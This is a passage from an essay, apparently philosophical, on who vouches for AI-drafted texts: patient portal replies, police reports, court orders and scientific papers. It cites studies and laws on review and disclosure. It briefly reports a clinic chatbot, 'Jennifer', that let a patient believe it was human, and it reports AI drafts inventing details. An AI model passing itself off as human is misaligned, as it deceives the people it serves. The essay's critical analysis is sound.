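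Some acts, then, need only a responsible signer, someone who can judge the text, has done so and will answer for it. Examples are the bishop's letter, "It is safe to cross" and a preacher's explanation of a Greek word. Other acts need the speaker to have the state of mind they express, because that is what the audience wants from them. Assertions have sincerity conditions too, but residents don't need the engineer to believe the bridge is safe if her evidence is good. We can tell the two kinds of act apart by asking whether the audience could accept the speaker admitting afterwards, "It was all correct and I'll answer for it, but I didn't mean it." Residents could accept that from the grieving engineer who trusted the tests but couldn't believe the bridge was safe, whereas a congregation couldn't easily accept it from a preacher who had just told them how God had comforted him.

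Apologies and condolences also need the speaker's own state of mind. A company director can sign an apology, accept all the blame and pay compensation, and the injured person may still be waiting for someone to be sorry. The Vanderbilt students had a similar complaint about their deans' condolence message. The words can come from anywhere. People have long sent sympathy cards with a stranger's verse inside, and many of the senders were truly sad, though checking the verse couldn't have made them sad.

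Words can come before the state of mind they express. In 1738 John Wesley, who later founded Methodism, thought he should stop preaching because he lacked faith. His friend Peter Böhler advised him to "preach faith till you have it", and Wesley carried on. Parents who make a child say sorry hope the child will come to feel sorry, and sometimes the child does.

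## What does a doctor vouch for in an AI-drafted reply?

A doctor replying to a patient often has to answer for the reply, which is mostly what signing a county notice involves, and also mean it, as a preacher must mean a sermon. The patient wants a medical judgement that a competent person takes responsibility for, and she may also want to know that her doctor has given her some thought.

Many American patients write to their doctors through a portal, a website or app linked to their medical records. Olsen (2026), in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*, reports that patients wrote 153% more of these messages in 2025 than in 2020. Office visits rose too, so the messages don't seem to have replaced them. More than 100 health systems use AI to help handle the messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The record system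 drafts a reply and shows it to the clinician with the patient's message. She can send the draft, edit it, or write her own, and whatever she sends goes out under her name.

Suppose a mother writes that her son Sam has been vomiting since yesterday, is thirsty all the time and keeps needing the toilet. The draft reads:

> I'm so sorry to hear that Sam is unwell. This is most likely a stomach virus. Please give him small sips of fluid and let him rest.

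A doctor who sends this reply has given a diagnosis and expressed concern. She can check the diagnosis, but not the concern, against the mother's message and Sam's record. The software may have written the words of concern before she knew Sam was ill.

### Twenty doctors and four bad drafts

Sam's symptoms could be signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill a child without urgent treatment. In a simulation published in 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors would catch this kind of mistake. They asked 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area to review and edit AI-generated replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the replies contained serious errors. One had a typo in the name of a drug, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's ketoacidosis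 for a stomach bug.

On average, the 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and one doctor corrected all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. At least 13 doctors missed any given error, and Medical Economics reports that only five caught the ketoacidosis. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent it unchanged.

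At least 13 doctors missed an error and no more than nine sent the draft untouched, so at least four edited a faulty draft and left the error in. A doctor's edits therefore don't show that she has checked the part that matters.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, 75% thought the drafts were safe to use and 70% thought they were accurate. Yet 19 of the 20 had sent at least one reply containing an error, including at least 14 of the 15 who thought the drafts were safe. Biro and colleagues suspect that the doctors' attention slipped because most of the drafts were fine.

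Twenty doctors and four errors are too few to show how often this happens in real clinics. The doctors may have been careless because their mistakes couldn't harm a patient, but they also knew that researchers would review their work. The figures also don't show how many of the doctors would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves.

The doctors who sent the stomach-bug reply probably came to believe the diagnosis by reading it in the draft, just as the engineer had no view of the bridge until she saw the letter. Like her, they added little support to what the software had written.

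### What no sentence in the reply states

Advice about stomach viruses can be accurate in every sentence and still be the wrong reply to Sam's mother. By sending it, the doctor also vouches, without saying so, that she has read the mother's message and found nothing in it that calls for a different response. She could look up every claim in the draft and still miss that a different response was needed. To catch that, she has to start from the mother's message and think about what she would have written.

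Sometimes the right reply asserts very little. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who was worried about constant nausea. The AI replied that the medication might require some changes to her diet. The physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

This example comes from *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, which Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues presented in July 2026. Clinicians wrote the replies in the study's 146,000 conversations, which date from January 2020 to September 2024, although Dartmouth describes it as a study of a portal that uses AI to draft replies. The hospital wasn't using the researchers' models on live messages. The researchers trained their models on most of the conversations, then compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies on smaller test sets.

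They tested three small models that a hospital could run itself (Llama 3, Aloe and Qwen3) and three larger ones (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS). The small models, before any adaptation, wrote replies with quite different contents from the clinicians':

| Share of replies that include | Clinicians | Small models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empathy | 85% | 94% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
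| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% |
| Coordination of care, such as a promise to get in touch | 45% | 78% |

The models usually gave an assessment and hardly ever asked a question, while the clinicians asked more and asserted less. The clinicians' figures are somewhat idealised, because the researchers paid some of them to write exemplary replies guided by a list of these themes. Training and better instructions also made the models ask many more questions. Still, a doctor who approves a draft from a model without these improvements may give the patient a diagnosis when she would otherwise have waited for more information. She may also promise a phone call without knowing it.

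The researchers estimate that starting from the best AI drafts would save a clinician only about a quarter of the editing needed to reach the reply she wanted. But starting from another clinician's reply would save about the same, 24%. Doctors differ a lot in what they would tell the same patient. For example, some add instructions for what to do if things get worse, while others think these burden patients more than they help.

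A doctor who finds nothing wrong with a draft can honestly vouch for it as acceptable care, but approving a text isn't the same as writing it, as Schwitzgebel argued about philosophy. Most patients would probably settle for her approval when they need a refill. But a patient who has seen the doctor for ten years and writes to ask what *she* would do wants more than a reply the doctor doesn't object to.

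### How often clinicians use the drafts

In real clinics, doctors seem less inclined to accept AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They used the drafts 19.4% of the time. Better instructions to the AI had raised the rate from 12% to 20%.

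Other early trials found similar rates. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts overall, and only 2.6% with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and found that clinicians nearly always needed to edit the drafts in live pilots.

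This is only partly reassuring. A busy doctor can ignore a draft that is too long or beside the point without checking it closely. In New York, the software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered, so many of the unused drafts may never have been read. The dangerous drafts are those that seem good enough to use, and these studies don't show how carefully clinicians read them.

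*AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a newer and much larger study of reply speed, covering 983,154 replies by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University's medical centre, which introduced Epic's drafting tool in December 2024. Replies took 8.6% longer overall to reach patients after clinicians got the tool, but 29.5% less time when they used it, though they may have used it mostly for easy messages. The researchers didn't measure whether the replies were right, so the faster ones could reflect less typing, less thinking or both.

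The drafts are also likely to improve. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages from cancer patients without knowing which system had written them. On a five-point scale, Epic's drafts scored 2.95, compared with 4.27 for a system using GPT-4.1 and 4.39 for one using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models are already well behind the best available. If clinics install better ones, doctors will probably send a larger share of drafts unedited. More of what patients read would then depend on the doctor's review, though that needn't mean more bad advice.

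### Who is sorry that Sam is unwell?

When doctors do edit drafts, they seem to concentrate on the medicine. In one of the trials that Hu and colleagues reviewed, examples showed doctors changing the substance of a draft and keeping its pleasantries. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) reports that doctors spent the most editing time per message on clinical interpretation, though small scheduling changes added up to more time overall. Concentrating on the medicine is a sensible use of limited time, since a wrong dose is more likely to hurt someone than an unneeded "I'm so sorry." But it means the doctor is least likely to have thought about the sentence describing her own feelings.

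Doctors who write their own replies often say little about feelings. *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages* examined 483 clinician replies to patients who had given an opening for empathy. About 68% acknowledged what the patient had expressed, 13% went further and confirmed it, and one message shared a feeling or experience. AI replies tend to be worded with more empathy. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, clinicians graded 157 replies from a care team and 157 from a bot. They preferred the care team's replies for completeness, correctness and clarity, and the bot's for empathy.

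*Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) notes that critics call this "artificial empathy". The criticism is fair if nobody cares about the patient, but a doctor may be concerned about Sam and too rushed to say so. Sarah Preum, who worked on the Dartmouth study, suggests that AI could nudge doctors to show more understanding. As with the engineer's apology, the draft may prompt real feeling. If it doesn't, most parents will probably take the sentence as a courtesy.

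The case is different when sympathetic words imply that the doctor has done something. Seegmiller and colleagues give "You've been doing a great job with your tapering" as an example of an empathetic reply. A patient coming off a drug will take this to mean that the doctor has followed their progress. If the software found the tapering plan in the record and the doctor didn't look, the praise gives a false impression of attention, even if the patient really is doing well. Doctors can check their attention, unlike their sympathy, because they know whether they opened the record. If they didn't, they can open it now or delete the sentence.

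Campos and colleagues also describe a patient who messaged a chatbot called Jennifer about refills and an appointment, believing Jennifer was a clinic representative. Jennifer was friendly and chatted about personal matters, and the patient learned it was a chatbot only when she came in and asked to say hello. Sam's mother is better off, because a real doctor has at least seen her message and decided to send the reply. How much better off depends on how closely the doctor read it.

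### What patients at Duke preferred

For *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system between October and December 2023. Participants read an imaginary patient's question about a refill, a side effect or a possible cancer on a scan, then judged a reply. Physicians had written some of the replies. GPT-3.5 had written the others, which physicians had checked and minimally changed. The researchers labelled each reply as human, as AI or not at all, regardless of who had written it.

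People rated the AI's replies 0.30 points higher for satisfaction on a five-point scale, and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. But a label naming AI as the author lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with one naming a human, and by 0.09 points compared with no label. The seriousness of the question made no significant difference to this.

Ratings of unlabeled messages didn't differ significantly from ratings of messages labeled as human-written. Cavalier and colleagues think people may assume a human wrote the message unless told otherwise, much as the email readers in Zhu and Molnar's study did.

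Disclosing AI authorship lowered satisfaction only slightly. Overall, 78% of people were satisfied when the label named a computer, compared with 82% when it named a person. The effects of author and label seemed to be independent, so an AI reply labelled as AI should still score about 0.17 points higher than a human reply labelled as human.

The preference for AI deserves some caution. The survey used only three questions, with one AI reply and one human reply to each. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed, so people may have liked the detail rather than the AI's way of writing. Nobody was waiting for their own scan results. GPT-3.5 was already an old model in late 2023, so we can't tell from the survey how patients would rate the replies they might get now.

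Still, the AI's biggest advantage was in making people feel cared for. The doctor may not be wrong to spend the time she saves on somebody else, but patients who don't suspect AI may think she spent it writing to them.

### "Written by Dr. T."

The researchers also asked participants to rank five ways of disclosing AI. The most popular, which 33% of the 893 respondents put first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools."

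This label is often wrong about who wrote the message. It is accurate if Dr. T. wrote the reply and used software to shorten it. If the software wrote it and Dr. T. changed two words, she is the principal, in Goffman's sense, but not the author. "Support" also suggests that the software did the smaller part of the work, and "automated tools" could mean a spellchecker. The label would have been inaccurate for the GPT-3.5 replies in the survey, which physicians had barely changed.

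The team had written all five labels to disclose AI while keeping patients comfortable, and Hu and colleagues point out that people chose the shortest. Patients may also have liked seeing a doctor's name first because it told them whom to ask. The label's popularity therefore doesn't show that they want to believe something false. A label could tell patients whom to ask and still describe the work accurately: "An AI system drafted this reply. Dr. T. read your message and checked the reply before sending it."

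That version is harder to print automatically because it reports something Dr. T. did. If the portal adds it to every message, it will be false whenever she only skims the draft.

Cavalier and colleagues think that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, and that hiding it would worsen an already unequal relationship. They also think it would be ethically reasonable, but hard in practice, to let each patient choose whether to be told about AI.

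### California's exemption

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), in force since January 2025, requires clinics, health facilities and doctors' offices to put a notice on messages about a patient's health that were produced by generative AI. In a letter or email, the notice must appear prominently at the beginning. The message must also explain how to reach a human. Messages about appointments and billing are exempt. Facilities that break the law may face civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, while physicians answer to their medical boards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024).

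The law doesn't apply to a message "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider". Legislators added this exemption while the bill was pending, as the Medical Board of California (2024) noted in supporting it. The exemption covers almost all of the ordinary portal workflow. If Sam's doctor reads the draft about the stomach virus and sends it, the law doesn't require anyone to tell Sam's mother that AI wrote it.

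The text defines "clinic" and "artificial intelligence" but not "read and reviewed". It doesn't require the reviewer to open the patient's record, know the patient or be the person whose name is on the reply, and it doesn't require anyone to record the review. The European Commission's guidelines on public texts are much stricter, since they rule out a quick approval and require the reviewer to examine the substance.

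The exemption makes sense if its purpose is to ensure that somebody answers for the advice. A licensed provider has read the message, and Sam's mother can complain to a board that has power over that provider. Replies that tired doctors write unaided also contain mistakes, and nobody labels those. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to have a person look at each draft, and they would lose that reason if they had to print the notice anyway.

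The exemption makes less sense if it assumes that a reviewed message is safe enough to need no warning. The doctors in Biro's simulation only had to review drafts, and they still missed two-thirds of the faulty ones. If they had been treating patients in California, those replies would presumably have qualified for the exemption. Fifteen of the 20 doctors would have sent a parent the wrong advice about a child with ketoacidosis, with no notice that AI had drafted it.

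A notice that software wrote the reply might have prompted that parent to phone the clinic and ask whether the doctor had noticed how much her son was drinking. She might also have ignored it, and other parents might distrust good advice because of the label. The Duke survey measured satisfaction, so it can't show which reaction would be more common. But it suggests that patients wouldn't mind the notice much, which weakens one of the main reasons for leaving it out.

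As with the teachers' feedback, a plain AI notice would mislead if the doctor had spent ten minutes on Sam's record before approving the draft. Under the law, a clinic can either include a notice that doesn't mention the doctor's work or send the reply without a notice, leaving the AI's role undisclosed. The law also allows the doctor to add a sentence about what she checked.

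## Whose statement is an AI-drafted official document?

A police officer signs an arrest report because she was there, and most of what she signs is first-person report, like the engineer's "I inspected the bridge on Tuesday". A doctor who approves a reply about a sick child wasn't there when he fell ill, and nobody expects her to write as if she had been.

Courts rely heavily on these reports. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that a police report is often the only official record of an incident and can influence whether a suspect stays in jail before trial and what plea bargain he gets. The officer may also have to testify a year later, relying mainly on the report to remember what happened.

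### From a microphone to "I"

Some American police departments now draft reports with Draft One, made by Axon, which also sells Tasers and body cameras. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) explains the steps. When an officer stops recording, her camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. Five minutes later she can ask for a draft. She selects the recording, enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether she made an arrest, and picks a length between about 200 and 800 words. The software then suggests details she could add by typing or dictating. A language model turns this material into a narrative, written in the first person unless the department chooses otherwise.

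Draft One doesn't process the video, according to EFF, a digital rights group that investigated the product in 2025. The officer has to supply anything that nobody said aloud, so Axon encourages officers to say what they see as they work. The draft has a blank wherever the report needs something the recording lacks. Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* includes a sample draft that describes a driver thanking an officer for letting him off, and leaves a blank for the "justification for issuing a warning instead of a citation". An officer who gave the warning because her shift was ending may fill the blank with a better reason that she thought of only afterwards.

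The software can also misinterpret what it did hear. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) recalls a draft from Heber City, Utah, in which an officer turned into a frog because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. No officer would sign that, but other errors would be much easier to miss. Suppose an officer tells a driver she thinks he has been drinking, and he says "yeah" every few seconds to show he is listening. EFF asks whether the software would treat this as agreement, or even as a confession. An officer could easily miss the mistake in "The driver agreed that he had been drinking", especially as anyone who checks the recording will hear him say "yeah".

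Language models add to what they transcribe because they fill in details that usually appear together. *SB 524* (2025), a briefing for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, mentions a medical system that described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user when the patient had talked about pine needles in the yard.

After editing the draft, the officer types her name under a statement. In Axon's default wording, she says she has reviewed the report in detail, believes it to be "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events", and is willing to testify to it. Draft One is off by default for felonies and arrests, but departments can turn it on. The US Justice Department's COPS Office reports that police in Boulder, Colorado, started with minor incidents and then decided to use it for everything, including a sexual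 assault case.

### What the officer remembers

The default statement is about the officer's recollection, which the draft may have changed. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report of it. People whose report contained false details did worse on memory tests. The false details also affected how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Actively looking for errors and watching body-camera footage both largely helped.

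These people had only read about the incident, and an officer who was there should have a stronger memory to check the draft against. But she may have been to four similar calls that night, and could confuse them.

Footage is also a better check on what happened than on what the officer perceived. Suppose her microphone picks up a passenger muttering about a knife, which she didn't hear. The draft reads "The passenger mentioned a knife", and she signs it. A court deciding whether she was right to draw her gun will want to know what she knew when she drew it. The sentence she signed is true, but it suggests that she had heard about the knife, and she may believe that herself by the time of the trial.

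The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organisation, thinks police departments shouldn't use this technology at all. It has since described the contamination of memory as unsolvable even in theory. That claim seems too strong. If an officer recorded her own account before seeing the draft, she and a court would at least have something to compare it with.

Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, recommends something similar in the Just Science podcast episode *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026). He wants officers to start with their own notes or dictation, let the AI put them in order, and then go through every sentence. He also expects officers who only review drafts to remember less. He says a sergeant will obviously remember a report he wrote better than another officer's report that he read. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because an officer reviewing a draft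 about her own arrest made the arrest herself. But she has still skipped writing the report, which would have made her ask herself what happened next and how she knew.

On the same podcast, Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, says his greatest fear is about an officer testifying in a homicide case. A defence lawyer asks whether the report is his, and the officer answers, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it." This is a poor excuse, for the same reasons that apply to the engineer. It is also alarming to hear from a witness, because he may be telling the truth, in which case he can vouch only for having signed the report.

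### What California requires

California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires every police agency to have a policy on AI-drafted reports. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 524*, part of an archive of AI laws.

| What the law requires | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- |
| A notice naming each AI program used and stating that AI wrote the report "either fully or in part" | How much of it the AI wrote |
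| The officer's signature, verifying that she reviewed the report and that its facts are "true and correct" | How carefully she reviewed it |
| The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report | What happened between the first draft and the last |
| An audit trail showing who used the AI and which recordings it worked from | What else the officer told the software |
| No draft except the signed report is the officer's statement | Whether lawyers can question her about a draft |

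Under the last rule, the officer asserts what the report says when she signs it. The law defines the official report as the final version that the officer signs. Before then, a draft on a police computer may contain the sentence "I saw the driver reach under his seat" under her name, but she hasn't yet asserted it.

The rule also protects an officer who corrects the AI's draft. Without it, a defence lawyer could treat the first draft as her earlier account and accuse her of changing her story wherever she had fixed a mistake, so she would be safest fixing as little as possible. Under the rule, the lawyer can presumably still show her the draft and ask why she took a sentence out, but she can answer that the sentence was wrong and that she had never said it.

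California also asks her to vouch for more than Axon's default statement does. If the draft has altered her memory, the report may match her recollection and still be wrong. She could then sign Axon's statement truthfully, but if she signed California's she would have verified something false, though she might not be to blame. The two statements differ much as the belief and knowledge accounts of assertion do. California's wording suits a defendant better because he cares about the facts, but no wording can make an officer notice that her memory has changed.

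The state is stricter with police officers than with doctors. An AI-drafted message to a patient needs no AI notice if a doctor has reviewed it, but an officer must both review a report and disclose that AI was used. The difference is justified because patients and doctors mostly want the same thing, while a defendant needs to find the weak points in the officer's account, and how it was written may be one of them.

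The law sets no penalty for agencies that ignore it. It covers systems that draft from camera recordings and systems that rework a report the officer dictated, but it seems to leave out an officer who types her own report and pastes it into a chatbot for polishing. David Bernstein's two false citations got into his brief through the same kind of polishing.

Utah's SB 180, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (Utah Legislature, 2025), took effect in May 2025. It requires police agencies to have a policy on generative AI, and requires a disclaimer on any report or other police record written partly or wholly with it. According to AGORA's *Utah S.B. 180*, the author must also certify that the record is accurate. Utah therefore has roughly the first two of California's requirements, but not the duty to keep a first draft. A defendant there can learn that an AI helped to write the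 report and that an officer vouches for it, but may have no first draft to compare it with.

Some departments add checks of their own. Utah police told The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that officers must add at least 10% of the text themselves and remove errors that the software has planted. One of Axon's examples of a planted error is a sentence about a spy ring of "highly trained squirrels". Removing such an obvious error doesn't show that the officer checked subtler details, such as how the report treats the driver who kept saying "yeah". Meeting the 10% minimum doesn't show much either, because Axon's software counts moving words around as a change.

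### Who wrote which sentence

EFF investigated Draft One and found that usually nobody could tell which parts of a police report the AI had written. The software kept no drafts, so the AI's version was gone once an officer pasted the text into her report and closed the window. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, couldn't even list the reports officers had written with Draft One. EFF worried that an officer caught in a lie could blame the AI, and that no record would show otherwise.

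Axon had designed it this way. Its product manager told police customers that the company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches" for them and for prosecutors. Another Axon executive argued that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version. EFF replied that a word processor records one person's thinking, while Draft One's text comes from two parties. EFF's argument is stronger, because the AI's first draft shows what text the officer was given before she signed.

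The company itself could also learn from the drafts. Axon (2025) describes an analysis that compares the AI's draft with the report the officer submitted.

Axon has since offered departments a way to keep the first draft, to help them comply with laws like California's. The option is off by default, and it saves none of the edited versions. More seriously, Draft One doesn't store what the officer typed or dictated before it wrote the draft, only the fact that she added something. Suppose the first draft includes "I smelled alcohol on his breath". Audio can't record a smell, so either she supplied the sentence or the model made it up. The saved draft won't show which, and California's law doesn't require the audit trail to show it either.

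The officer is answerable for the sentence whether she dictated it or the model wrote it, but a jury deciding whether to believe it should care which happened. If she dictated it an hour after the arrest, it is evidence of what she smelled. It is very little evidence of that if the model wrote it because drunk-driving reports usually contain such a sentence, and she left it in because it sounded right.

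Even before AI, officers didn't always write reports in their own words. According to a Jotwell review of Ferguson's article, police reports often sound numbingly alike because officers reuse stock passages and change the names and dates. That is a fair reason not to idealise the old reports. But an experienced defence lawyer can recognise a stock passage, while an AI's additions are harder to spot because they include the correct street, car and driver's name.

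Witnesses have long sworn to statements that lawyers drafted for them, so Techdirt goes too far the other way in arguing that officers can't claim a report as their own under oath unless they wrote it. Officers can claim an AI-drafted report as their own, but only if they remember the events well enough to correct the draft. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, aren't yet prepared to rely on officers to do that, and they refuse any police narrative written with AI help.

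### Eighty reports and 92 senior officers

A supervisor normally has to approve a report as well, and might catch what the first reader missed. Adams and colleagues tested this with 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of which were AI-assisted, according to the ACLU. Their 92 reviewers were all sergeants or above and had been responsible for approving reports for an average of nearly 22 years. The reviewers didn't know which reports were AI-assisted, and their guesses were no better than a coin flip.

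They nevertheless rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, by enough to move a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. They also rated these reports as less complete, which makes sense, since the software works from a transcript and misses anything that wasn't said aloud. Ratings of overall quality did not reliably differ, and the reviewers approved both kinds of report equally often, about 22% of the time.

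The accuracy result calls for some caution because it rests on 20 AI-assisted reports, and a reviewer who wasn't at the scene can judge only how accurate a report seems. The result was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.038). Adams and colleagues add that all six separate quality ratings were worse for the AI-assisted reports. Six independent ratings would all point the same way by chance about 3% of the time, but these probably weren't independent, because someone who dislikes a report tends to mark it down on several measures.

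The ACLU concludes that experienced police managers can see that AI makes reports worse. The managers did rate the AI-assisted reports as less accurate and less complete, which gives that conclusion some support. But they were no more likely to send those reports back. They were strict with both kinds, and would have returned nearly four in five. They also failed to guess which reports involved AI, but that is less worrying because a supervisor's job is to judge the report.

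It isn't clear what departments gain in return. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes a different system. Officers rated its drafts 4.46 out of 5 and said it saved them about 22 minutes per report. But Adams's earlier trial of Draft One in Manchester, New Hampshire, found no time savings, although about half of the officers believed they had saved time. This may be partly good news, because officers may have used the time they saved on writing to check the drafts.

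### Two judges and their staff

A judge speaks almost entirely for the court and isn't a witness to the case in front of her. Law clerks, often recent graduates, have drafted opinions for American federal judges for generations, and lawyers know it. Having an AI draft them might therefore seem a small change.

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out mistakes in them. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss an investors' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. His opinion contained quotations that weren't in the cases it cited. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named plaintiffs who weren't in the case and misquoted the law. When the state's lawyers asked what had happened, he at first declined to explain.

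Senator Chuck Grassley also asked, and in October he published the judges' replies. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with the draft. Both said the documents had gone out before their usual review.

Wingate's order bound Mississippi's officials from the day the court issued it, no matter how closely he had read it, just as the bishop's letter moves the priest to another parish. In this respect a court order is more like a referee's whistle than an assertion. But an order also gives reasons, which are assertions about what the law says and what the parties have shown. Mississippi had to obey Wingate's order even though some of its stated reasons were about different plaintiffs.

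Having a clerk or an AI write the reasons can also remove a check on the decision. American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write" when they have decided a case but find that they can't set out their reasons, and some then change their minds. A clerk who gets stuck can tell the judge, but a language model will usually produce a fluent opinion for whichever side it is told to favour.

Italy's Law 132 of 2025 reserves to the judge every decision about interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. It lets other public officials use AI only as support and makes them solely responsible for the outcome. The law is clearer about who must make a judge's decisions than about who must write her reasons. A judge who decided a case on her own and then had an AI explain why would arguably comply, but the losing side might be reading reasons that had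 never occurred to her.

### An ordinance and a speech

Legislators have also used AI to draft official text. In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, passed an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. Councillor Ramiro Rosário then revealed that ChatGPT had written it and that he had put it to his 35 colleagues without changing a word. He told the Associated Press that they would never have voted on it if he had told them beforehand.

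Rosário kept quiet so that his colleagues would go on assuming a person had written the ordinance, which counts as deception by Joseph Ellin's definition. But the ordinance is no worse as a law, because it doesn't report what Rosário saw or felt, his colleagues could all read it, and it became law because they voted for it.

Political speeches are different because they tell people what the speaker thinks or plans to do. In May 2023 the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, read parliament part of a speech and then announced that ChatGPT had written it. She added that it had got some details of her government's programme wrong. If she had said nothing, the opposition could have held her to those details, but she disowned the passage straight away, which made it a demonstration of ChatGPT.

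### What citizens are owed

Becker (2026), in *Truth, text, and technology*, argues that citizens need more than an office that answers for an official text. She thinks the main danger of language models, and a more profound one than misinformation, is that they could damage the relationship between citizens and institutions, which depends on texts.

Becker thinks that relationship needs two kinds of author. The first is a fictional author, the People or the State, in whose name a judgment is issued and from whom it gets its authority. Democratically accountable officials interpret what this author requires. The second is the human author, whose reading and writing keep those texts open to change. She thinks people begin to treat a model's output as indisputable truth when they ought to be arguing about it. She rejects Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel's more welcoming view of humans and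 machines as co-authors, and would confine language models to auxiliary functions.

An accountable office does seem to be enough for some official texts. A driver who gets an automatic €50 speeding fine doesn't need anyone to have thought about him, because the rule fixes the amount. If the camera was wrong, he needs a person who can cancel the fine. California already has a similar rule. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that when state agencies use generative AI to produce a direct message to someone about services or benefits, they must say so and explain how to reach a human employee.

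Signing an AI's draft isn't enough when the official has to use judgement. Suppose an immigration officer refuses an asylum claim in a letter that includes the sentence "I did not find your account credible." This sentence reports a conclusion the officer reached. If an AI wrote it and the officer signed the letter without forming a view, the sentence is false. Even if an appeal showed that the refusal was justified, the applicant would be right to complain that the officer had never considered whether the account was true.

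Becker is right that citizens are sometimes owed an official's own reasoning, but that doesn't mean they are owed the official's own words. They can reasonably insist that the reasons in a decision are the ones that led to it. A judge who dictates her reasons and has an AI put them in order meets that demand, and the AI's part could well count as an auxiliary function. A judge who types in the result and asks the AI for reasons doesn't meet it, even if she later reads and agrees with every one. The first draft and her instructions to the AI would show which she had done, but judges' drafts are traditionally confidential, so the losing side will usually have to take her word for it.

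## What do scientists answer for in a paper an AI wrote?

Readers of scientific papers take a good deal on trust, although the motto of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, is *Nullius in verba*, which means roughly "take nobody's word for it". Suppose a professor publishes a trial in which 40 patients tried a new painkiller. A reader can redo the arithmetic, but she wasn't on the ward, and made-up pain scores can look just like real ones. If an AI wrote the paper, she will want to know who is vouching for what it says about the patients.

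### Why an AI can't be an author

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes some of the best-known rules on authorship. Its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires an author to have contributed substantially to the design of the work or to its data, drafted the paper or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all of it. Being accountable means making sure that any question about the paper's accuracy or integrity is investigated and resolved.

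An AI system could arguably meet the first two conditions, but ICMJE holds that it can't meet the last. It currently says that chatbots "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, a section ICMJE (2026) added in January, repeats the ban on AI authors and makes humans responsible for checking anything an AI helped to generate. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals, had taken the same position within three months of ChatGPT's release. It added that an AI has no legal standing, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. The American Mathematical Society adopted COPE's statement as its policy in *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

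ICMJE's rule doesn't depend on how well an AI can think or write. If an AI supplies all the ideas and a person only reads and approves the paper, the AI fails the fourth condition and the person may fail the first. An author must meet all four, so the paper might have no author.

ICMJE doesn't require an author to write anything, as long as she reviews the draft critically. Someone who only helped with the writing doesn't qualify as an author and belongs in the acknowledgements, where ICMJE also wants authors to report an AI's help with the writing. Some conferences used to have stricter rules on AI-generated text. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, prohibited it in papers for 2026. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) allows it for 2027 if authors disclose it and remain fully responsible for the work.

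### The senior author who wrote nothing

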